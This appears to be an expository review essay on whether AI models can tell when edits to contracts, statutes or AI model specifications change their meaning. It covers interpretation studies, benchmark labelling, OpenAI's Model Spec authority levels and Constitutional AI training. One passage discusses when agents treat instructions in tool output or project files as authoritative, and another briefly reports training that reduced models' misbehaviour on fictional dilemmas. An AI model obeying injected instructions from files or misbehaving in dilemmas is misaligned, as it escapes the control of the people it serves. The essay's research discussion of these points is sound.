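Jonathan Choi, a law professor, tested rewording on a larger scale by having Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract disputes from Arbel and Hoffman. The models' preferences between the two possible answers varied considerably across the paraphrases, for every model and every method of extracting answers he tried.

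This design depends on the paraphrases preserving the meaning, which is hardest to guarantee in the cases courts have to decide. Changing "packing for shipment or distribution" to "packing for shipment or for distribution" looks like a paraphrase, but it decides the Maine case for the drivers. Choi's paraphrases covered the whole scenario, including the disputed term, and some changed the wording fairly substantially, so some of the variation may be a reasonable response to a different question.

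### Nine versions of one question

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting from the bench*, avoided this problem by changing only the form of the question, not the insurance policy or the facts. They used 138 scenarios based on real policies. In one, a driver's policy covers "car accessories", and an accident damages a GPS device in the car. The nine versions of the question asked, for example, whether the driver was covered, whether he was *not* covered, or whether the model disagreed with the statement that he was covered. Two were multiple-choice questions with the options in opposite orders.

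The researchers tested 15 models, including GPT-4, GPT-2 and several sizes of Llama 3, on 138 scenarios. Models gave equivalent answers to all nine questions in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. Three models gave the same answer to the plain yes-or-no question in every scenario.

The headline figure understates GPT-4's consistency. GPT-4 gave equivalent answers to at least eight of the nine questions in 68 of the 138 scenarios, compared with about five expected from random guessing. One question asked whether the model disagreed that someone was not covered, which many people would also get wrong. However, even without the four most troublesome versions, models were unanimous only 33% of the time.

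The effect of option order also depended on training. The base version of Llama 3 70B, trained only to predict text, judged people to be covered in 83% of scenarios when "covered" was option A and 4% when it was option B. The version also trained to follow instructions did so in 32% and 34%, so its overall rate hardly depended on the order. It still had trouble with negation, judging people to be covered in 43% of scenarios when asked if they were covered and 87% when asked if they were not.

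Purushothama and colleagues chose models with little training beyond these two stages, apart from GPT-4, because they were challenging Newsom's argument that models learn how people use words from training on so much text. The results are strong evidence against relying on exposure to text alone, but weaker evidence about newer models that reason at length before answering. In a follow-up study that Purushothama and colleagues describe, Dawson Petersen and two co-authors found that GPT-5 with reasoning was relatively robust to changes in the question.

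### Agreement with ordinary readers

A model can be consistent and still be wrong about what people understand. The insurance scenarios came from an earlier survey of more than 1,300 American English speakers, with about 30 answers for each scenario. Purushothama and colleagues compared the share of people who thought the policy applied with how strongly each model favoured that answer. GPT-4's preferences on the plain yes-or-no question matched best, accounting for 60% of the variation in the human shares (R² = 0.60). The instruction-trained Llama 3 70B reached 0.52, and no other model exceeded 0.27.

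Part of the mismatch between GPT-4 and people could come from how the question was worded. In one scenario, a policy covers damage from a sudden flow of water from an "internal source", such as a burst pipe. A sculptor fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks and the paint ruins the walls. GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of people did. The prompt asked GPT-4 to consider how ordinary speakers would understand "internal source", wording the researchers had added to the survey scenario. A bathtub plausibly is an internal source, and the main objection to coverage is that paint is not water. GPT-4 may have focused on the phrase the prompt singled out.

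The two sides also interpret similar numbers differently. After the researchers used the human answers to choose the best cut-off, GPT-4 matched the majority in 83% of scenarios, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". Eric Martínez, using questions from decided US cases, found that GPT-4 agreed with most laypeople 78% of the time, or 83% when the laypeople had a clear majority. He concluded that models can track popular understanding at least as well as courts do, since judges and lawyers often disagree with laypeople too. Purushothama and colleagues reply that a judge should hesitate to trust a tool that is wrong a fifth of the time and doesn't reliably indicate when.

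Martínez's comparison is fair if the alternative is a judge's own intuition about ordinary usage, but less helpful if the court could run a survey. Petersen's result with GPT-5 suggests that better models may become consistent before their answers match people's, because GPT-5's answers still did not correlate well with them.

Kruse (2026) instead defends using a model to simulate a survey. He had GPT-4o play the 2,835 participants in a 2020 study of what counts as a "vehicle", giving each one realistic demographic details. The distribution of simulated answers did not differ statistically significantly from the real one (p = 0.915). This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the distributions match, and it covers only one word, from a study published years before GPT-4o. Kruse addresses the risk that the study's results were in the model's training data, and he proposes a fixed prompt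 to prevent users from trying different prompts until they get the answer they want. A fixed prompt would still need testing on terms that no one has surveyed yet.

Newsom has since defended a more limited use, saying at an event described in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* that judges should not ask a chatbot to decide the question in the case. His former clerk Alana Frederick argued that textualists need prediction, provided the models learn from good data on how people understand language. Carissa Chen, whose experiments prompted the event, was more sceptical. She had sent more than 800,000 queries about 100 questions of interpretation to 16 commercial models and found that irrelevant remarks, such as praise for the colour red, could affect the answers.

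Chen suggested that a question might have a clear ordinary meaning if many models give the same answer under many prompts. The same test could help separate routine edits from disputed ones, but it would need to check whether the agreement comes from shared habits, such as choosing option A.

Others accept the criticism of language models and propose a different kind of AI. Kieffaber et al. (2025) reply to Choi in *LLMs Are Bad Judges. So Use a Classifier Instead*. They report that their own system, Arbitrus, was perfectly consistent in a smaller version of his test. However, they are recommending their own product, and a system that ignored the question would be just as consistent.

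Waldon and colleagues suggest using models to find arguments that a judge might have overlooked. This would suit disputed edits well, because the model would not have to predict which side a court would take. A lawyer could ask for the strongest argument that an edit changed the rule and the strongest argument that it did not, then check both against the drafting history.

### What disagreement does to labels and scores

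Benchmarks for edits usually need one correct label for each item, so someone has to choose whose reading to use. Different groups of experts can give systematically different answers. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o an appeal that earlier researchers had given to professional judges and law students. Precedent strongly affected the decisions of GPT-4o and the students, and sympathy for a party did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern. GPT-4o would therefore score higher on a benchmark labeled by the students than on one labeled by the judges.

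*Judge AI* (2026), a later paper on the experiment, reports that GPT never mentioned policy in its written reasons, whereas 16% of judges and 63% of students did. The earlier researchers had also found that three judges voted to reverse a conviction but gave reasons for upholding it. More careful annotation can remove disagreements in human labels that come from slips like these, but not disagreements like the split in Pulsifer.

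Genuine disagreement limits the score that even an ideal model can reach. If 60% of competent readers say that an edit changed the rule, a model that always gives the majority view will agree with a randomly chosen reader 60% of the time. No single answer can do better. Taking a vote among several annotators helps less than one might expect:

| Share of readers who hold the majority view | Best possible agreement with one reader | Chance that a panel of five votes for the majority view |
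|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 99% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% |
| 60% | 60% | 68% |

With a 60–40 split, two separate panels of five would give the edit different labels 43% of the time.

A test might contain 100 edits, 80 on which all readers agree and 20 that divide them 60–40. If one reader supplied the labels, a model that always gave the majority view would score 92 on average. If a panel of five supplied them, it would score about 94. A model that scored 98 would probably have been lucky or have learned the habits of those particular annotators. A two-point gap between models might come entirely from the disputed edits, where a higher score means little.

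Disagreement among readers is a practical concern, since the law students who rated FrJUDGE's simplifications differed widely. Purushothama and colleagues compared models with the share of readers on each side, which avoids forcing a single label onto a divided group. Sampling error limits how closely any model can match those shares. If 60% of the public held a view, a sample of 30 people could easily show anything from 42% to 78%. This error probably doesn't explain most of GPT-4's shortfall from a perfect R², unless nearly all the scenarios divided people about equally.

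Scores need a lower baseline as well as an upper limit. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 LLM judges in *Reliability without Validity* and warn that raw agreement overstates the judges' ability because it includes agreement by chance. On the insurance questions, a constant answer scores 61%, so GPT-4's 83% covers only a little over half the distance from that baseline to 100%.

A benchmark could handle disputed edits by keeping every annotator's answer, scoring the undisputed edits separately and accepting "disputed" as an answer where the evidence supports it. For legal texts, it would also have to record the jurisdiction and the date, since a later ruling can reverse a label. High agreement between annotators, as in RegTrack, does not guarantee that an edit is undisputed. Annotators have little reason to search for a second reading of a clause, unlike the lawyers for the Maine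 delivery drivers, who found one when years of overtime pay were at stake.

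## Revised specifications for AI models

Companies that build AI models also write and revise rules for them. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. These companies can rewrite an unclear rule, which is all a legislature can do, but they can also retrain the model that has to follow it.

### How an edit reaches a model

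The fastest way to give a model a revised specification is to put it in the prompt. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) describes a content moderation system at Cisco that works this way. For each conversation, a model receives a document of up to several hundred lines that defines a category such as harassment, and decides whether the conversation fits. An edit to the document, including any mistake in it, takes effect with the next conversation.

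Training takes longer. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps of Constitutional AI, the method Anthropic introduced in 2022. A model answers a prompt, a copy of it criticises the answer using a randomly chosen principle, and the first model revises the answer. Developers train a new model on the revised answers. That model then writes pairs of answers, a judge model picks the one that better fits a randomly chosen principle, and further training rewards answers like the ones picked. According to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), Anthropic also uses its 2026 constitution directly in training, including for synthetic data and for ranking responses.

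An edited principle affects a trained model only through new training examples, possibly just a few. If developers sampled evenly from 56 principles, they would use the edited one for about 2% of comparisons, and its old and new versions would lead to the same choice in many of those.

If a team files a real amendment as a rewording, it has no reason to produce new training examples, and the model keeps its old behaviour while the published text describes something else. The opposite mistake leads the team to train the model for a change that nobody made. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that conflicts with the specification.

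If a model still follows the old version of a rule, that does not prove it failed to detect the edit. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, so the model may not yet have had the relevant training.

Some edits change the requirement but call for no training. The Model Spec once advised models to show their work before answering hard calculation problems. OpenAI explained in March 2026 that newer models learn to do this anyway. Deleting such advice changes the rule, because models are then allowed to give only the answer, but OpenAI presumably doesn't want them to stop showing their work. OpenAI also sometimes revises the text instead of the model when training produces behaviour that conflicts with the text.

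### From "Platform" to "Root"

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives each instruction an authority level, which determines what a model should do when instructions conflict. The February 2025 version distinguished platform-level rules from defaults that users or developers could override. On September 12, 2025, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announced that the top level had been "renamed from Platform to Root and elevated above System". Until then, Platform and System had equal authority.

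The new name alone would preserve the meaning, like renaming "outage" everywhere in a contract. The new ranking is a different matter. System messages are instructions that OpenAI can add to a conversation, for example in ChatGPT, and they can conflict with a top-level rule:

| A top-level rule conflicts with | Platform equal to System | Root above System |
|---|---|---|
| A user's request | The rule wins | The rule wins |
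| A developer's instruction | The rule wins | The rule wins |
| A system message | The ranking does not decide | The rule wins |

The third row is a distinguishing case, so the requirement changed unless another clause had already settled such conflicts. OpenAI's statement that the two levels had been equal suggests that the old ranking did not settle them, although its stated purpose of "making clear" which parts of the Model Spec cannot be overridden by anything in a conversation sounds like a clarification.

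A model that compared a single section before and after the revision would detect only that the label "Platform" had become "Root". It would need the passage that ranks the levels to identify the change in meaning.

OpenAI's earlier reorganisation of the authority levels, in February 2025, raised a similar question. The outside commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* described the new list of levels as clearer but mostly not a functional change. The same revision also moved the rules that once stood above the ranking into it. The commentary inferred that whoever held platform-level authority could now change the other rules, which would be a substantive change.

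Many other edits are trivial. The opening paragraphs of OpenAI's Model Spec have the same words in the April 2025 and October 2025 versions, but the straight apostrophes in "OpenAI's" became curly. A program that compares characters would flag each of these changes.

The October 2026 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec mixed several kinds of edit. According to the release note copied in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, OpenAI changed its name for the model from "the assistant" to "GPT", reorganised the guidance around five values, adjusted some default behaviours and removed most of the detailed advice on style. The new name affects sentences throughout the document, which makes the few changed defaults harder to find. OpenAI had already said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it would not write a blog post for every update, so outsiders sometimes have to compare the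 versions themselves.

### Rewriting rules until the readings agree

He et al. tested whether a model could make ambiguous rules clearer. They started with 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution, which a judge model had used to choose between two answers. They rewrote each principle as a rule for a single answer, so an instruction to choose the response that "most supports and encourages freedom" became a duty to support and encourage freedom.

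That conversion changes the requirement. A judge comparing two soup recipes can follow the original principle by picking either one, since neither supports freedom more than the other. Read literally, the new version is broken by both recipes. The experiment therefore shows how models handle these 56 rules, but gives only indirect evidence of how they would handle Anthropic's principles.

To simulate readers who disagree, the researchers gave one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, 12 strategies for interpreting rules, adapted from Scalia and Garner's guide to legal texts. One strategy told it to follow the ordinary meaning of the words and ignore their purpose, another to serve the purpose even if that meant departing from the words. Under each strategy, the model decided whether a chatbot's answer complied with a rule. The researchers measured disagreement by entropy:

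H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here *p* is the share of the 12 readings on which the answer complied. Entropy is 0 if all 12 agree, about 0.41 if one differs, and 1 if they split six to six.

The researchers picked the five rules with the highest average entropy and had a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, rewrite them in two ways. In the first, a prompt showed the model three conversations that had divided the readings. It proposed ten revisions per round, and the researchers kept the one with the lowest entropy, stopping when a round brought little improvement or after ten rounds. In the second, they trained the model by reinforcement learning, with this reward for each revision:

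reward = 0.8 × (1 − average entropy) + 0.2 × (1 − edit distance)

Edit distance is the share of characters that changed, so it discourages wholesale rewriting but barely penalises a change from "must" to "may". No part of the reward measured whether the requirement had stayed the same.

The final test used 5,000 other conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT. The best revisions all came from a model trained on the five rules together:

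| Subject | Original duty | Revised duty | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture and cruelty | "discourage and oppose" | "not promote or condone" | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, property and related rights | "respect" | "not infringe upon" | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought, speech and religion | "respect" | contain nothing that "violates" | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Threats to humanity | "minimize" | "prioritize actions that reduce" | 0.413 | 0.033 |
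| Long-term risks | "minimize" | "prioritize actions that reduce" | 0.337 | 0.016 |

These are large reductions, but a rule can have low entropy and still be bad. All 12 readings would also agree on a rule that every answer breaks. The prompted method rewrote the duty to minimise long-term risks to require "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme", and readers can easily agree on whether an answer contains a song.

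Agreement among 12 readings by one model may not carry over to other models either. In another experiment, He and colleagues had five models judge the same 5,000 conversations without any strategy. On a rule about equality and discrimination, at least one model disagreed with the others in 94% of conversations, though the 12 strategies hardly disagreed about that rule. The strategies disagreed most on five rules, including those on torture and freedom of thought, but the five models disagreed on these two in only 24% and 21% of conversations, respectively. The researchers did not test the rewritten rules on the five models.

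The experiment also tested whether telling all five models to use the same strategy for interpreting the rules would reduce disagreement without editing them. The best strategy lowered average entropy on the equality rule from 0.81 to 0.55, but some strategies slightly raised it on a rule about preferring human control. Instructions on how to read a rule can evidently change verdicts as much as the rule's own words. OpenAI intends the Model Spec's preamble to help resolve ambiguities in the rest of the document, so editing the preamble could change the effect of rules whose wording stays the same.

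### What the human reviewers accepted

He and colleagues asked seven people whether each revision involved a "substantial shift in meaning". A score of 1 meant that the revision mostly preserved the meaning, −1 that it significantly changed it, and 0 that the reviewer was unsure. These are the average scores for all 35 revisions:

| How the model learned to revise | Torture | Privacy | Freedoms | Threats | Long-term risks |
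|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all five rules | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trained on the torture rule | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Trained on the privacy rule | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.20 | −0.71 |
| Trained on the freedoms rule | 0.29 | −0.14 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Trained on the threats rule | −0.14 | 0.14 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Trained on the long-term risks rule | 0.86 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.20 | −0.71 |
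| Prompted only | 0.00 | 0.57 | −0.17 | −0.80 | −0.86 |

According to the paper, a majority thought that 26 of the 35 revisions mostly preserved the meaning, including all five from the model trained on every rule. The prompted method passed on only one rule. (One of the 26 is doubtful, because an average of exactly zero cannot come from a majority of positive scores. The averages also imply that only six people scored the freedoms rule and five the threats rule.)

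The scores for the torture rule show how loose the standard was. All seven reviewers accepted a revision that requires an answer to "explicitly condemn and firmly oppose" torture and slavery. Four or five of them also accepted the version that only forbids promoting or condoning them. If a user asks when Britain abolished slavery and the chatbot gives only the date, the answer breaks the first revision but complies with the second. The two revisions therefore can't both mean the same as the original rule, and the reviewers who accepted both must have accepted at least one meaning-changing edit.

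The reviewers were answering a question about substantial shifts, and they might well have noticed the difference if they had seen the slavery case. This edit is easy to get wrong. He and colleagues themselves reverse the two versions when discussing it, presenting the prohibition as the original and the duty to oppose as the revision.

The scores were not perfectly repeatable either. The models trained on the privacy rule and on the long-term risks rule produced identical wording for all five rules, at least as the paper prints them. But the reviewers' average scores differ on two of them (1.00 against 0.86, and 0.71 against 0.86), so at least one reviewer gave the same sentence two different scores.

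### Whether a clarification preserves meaning

An edit that removes ambiguity settles cases that the old text left open. If a requirement is defined as a list of verdicts, one for every possible case, it is hard to say whether such an edit preserves the requirement, because readers of the old text disagreed on some of the verdicts.

One answer is that the old rule had a correct verdict all along, even where readers disagreed. An edit that gives that verdict preserves the meaning, and any other edit changes it. Courts often reason this way, but that doesn't much help someone who has to label an edit before a court has ruled. Another answer is that the old rule had no verdict in the open cases, so any edit that supplies one adds to the requirement, which means no clarification preserves meaning.

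A more practical approach is to check the cases on which readers already agreed. Suppose operators must report any "major outage", the document doesn't define the term, and a drafter proposes one of two definitions:

| Customers affected | Readers of the old text | "Major" means more than 1,000 | "Major" means more than 3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Agree that it is not major | Not major | Not major |
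| 5,000 | Disagree | Major | Not major |
| 2 million | Agree that it is major | Major | Not major |

The first definition keeps both agreed verdicts and settles the disputed one, so it clarifies the rule. The second reverses an agreed verdict, so it amends the rule, even if the drafter calls it a clarification.

He and colleagues could run this check on their own data. The original torture rule had an average entropy of 0.265. Even one dissenter among the 12 readings gives a conversation an entropy of 0.41, so all 12 must have agreed on at least 36% of the conversations, or about 1,800. If the revised rule gave the same verdicts on those conversations, it would be a clarification with respect to this set of readings. The paper reports how much the readings disagreed before and after the revision, but not how many of the agreed verdicts changed.

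A clarification in this sense can still require new training. In October 2025, OpenAI clarified that a model may sometimes treat tool output as having authority, if this fits what the user wants and has no unintended side effects. Suppose a coding agent opens a project file that tells contributors to run the tests before saving changes. An agent trained to ignore any instruction in a file would skip the tests, and its developer would want the clarified rule to change that. If the developer retrained only after edits that reversed an agreed verdict, the agent would keep skipping the tests.

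The difference between clarifying a rule and amending it may not matter much to the people affected. An operator with 5,000 customers offline could argue under the old text that it didn't have to report the outage, but the first definition removes that argument.

*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes marking each provision of an AI constitution as settled, contested or deliberately underdetermined, keeping minority versions of the contested ones in the document, and making revisions openly instead of through "silent edits". Anyone comparing two versions could then see from the marks that an edit had closed a question. But the marks would apply to whole provisions, and a provision can be clear in most cases and open in a few. People could also agree on a provision's wording without noticing that they read it differently, as the parties to many contracts have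 done.

### Models as editors

Developers increasingly ask models to draft the revisions. A model that edits a document for style may replace "often" with "always", and another model may then approve the result.

In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) tested the second step on 80 passages of ordinary prose, each with one planted change: 40 to modal words such as "may", 29 to words for frequency or quantity, and 11 to precision, such as "roughly" to "exactly". Four models judged whether the edited passage preserved the meaning of the original. They then judged a version in which Gemma 4 31B had also reworded everything around the edited sentence, but not the sentence itself. Finally, they judged the same rewrites with a short checklist in the prompt covering things like negation, frequency, scope and certainty.

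| Judge | Approved the edit alone | Approved it in a rewritten passage | Approved it with the checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

Every revision here changed the meaning of the original, so every approval was an error. Two of the judges caught almost every edit when the rest of the passage was identical, but missed between a quarter and a third of the same edits when the surrounding text had also changed. Sometimes a judge identified the edit and approved it anyway. In explaining one approval, DeepSeek described the change as a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift".

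The checklist's success is harder to interpret because the test had no harmless paraphrases of whole passages. The control for false alarms changed only a heading, so a judge using the checklist could do well by rejecting anything heavily reworded. With the checklist, GLM rejected 8 of 77 harmless heading changes.

The instructions told Gemma to keep every claim and qualification, but a review of 24 of its rewrites found a possible further shift in meaning in 20. Some of these shifts may be debatable, and the passages were prose rather than rules. Still, anyone who wants to change one clause of a specification and also tidy up the document would be wise to make the two edits separately, so that reviewers can compare the old and new clauses while the surrounding text is unchanged.

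The Cisco system gives models an even larger role in editing. A human points out a problem, for example that the system flags professional criticism as harassment. A model revises the relevant definition and checks it for conflicts with the rest of the document and with other categories. It can also find problems by giving the definition to models from different companies and tracing their disagreements to particular passages. The human accepts, rejects or redirects each edit. When a definition changes, the system regenerates everything that depends on it, including classifier prompts, instructions for human labellers, customer documentation and tests.

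Regenerating everything prevents one kind of missed change, where a prompt still contains the old rule after the definition is revised. It protects less against a mistake in the edit itself, because the new prompts and tests would both contain that mistake. Berlin and Swanda therefore also rerun each revised definition on the same conversations, to confirm that the edit solved the problem without causing others. Even a rewording that preserves the meaning could affect the results, because it would lead to new classifier prompts, and models sometimes change their verdicts when only a policy's wording changes.

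Models agreed with each other much more often when given the longer definitions. With one-paragraph definitions, pairs of models disagreed on between 2 and 66 of every 1,000 WildChat conversations, depending on the models and the category. With the full documents, the strongest models disagreed on fewer than 3. But the full documents also changed the verdicts. For example, they excluded fiction without a real target and hostility towards the AI, which models had flagged under the paragraph definitions. Much of the added detail therefore narrowed the categories as models had understood them. These experiments compare whole definitions, so they don't show how often a single edit has unintended effects.

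### Training on a changed clause

If a developer trains a model on examples of a new rule, the model may learn to handle only cases that resemble the examples. This was one reason Anthropic replaced its 2023 constitution. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026) reports that Claude had struggled to apply the earlier guidelines to new situations. The replacement relies more on explaining principles and less on rigid rules.

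Anthropic later published some evidence for that approach in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026), which describes experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing the dilemma. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score on that test but not its results on separate audits.

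These findings are encouraging for a developer who wants a model to behave better in general, but an edit to one clause requires a more precise change in behavior. After the authority levels changed in September 2025, for instance, a model should have changed how it handled conflicts between top-level rules and system messages, but not how it handled conflicts with users. Training that generalizes widely could extend the change to cases where it doesn't belong.

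*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents the test scenarios OpenAI uses to measure how well its models follow the Model Spec. The scenarios cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible, with a few examples each. OpenAI reports that newer models comply more often, and attributes a small part of the improvement to judging older models by policies written after their training. That part is the effect of revisions to the Spec, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one revision, because the models also differ in many other ways.

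No published experiment appears to have trained models on two versions of a specification that differ in a single clause. Small open models would be enough for a first attempt. Researchers could train one copy on the original text, one on a version with a real amendment and one on a version with a harmless rewording of the same clause. They could then test all three on cases that the amendment affects and cases that it doesn't, as Hu and colleagues did for edited policies in a prompt. A fourth copy, trained on the original text with a different random seed, would show how much behaviour varies between training runs without any edit.
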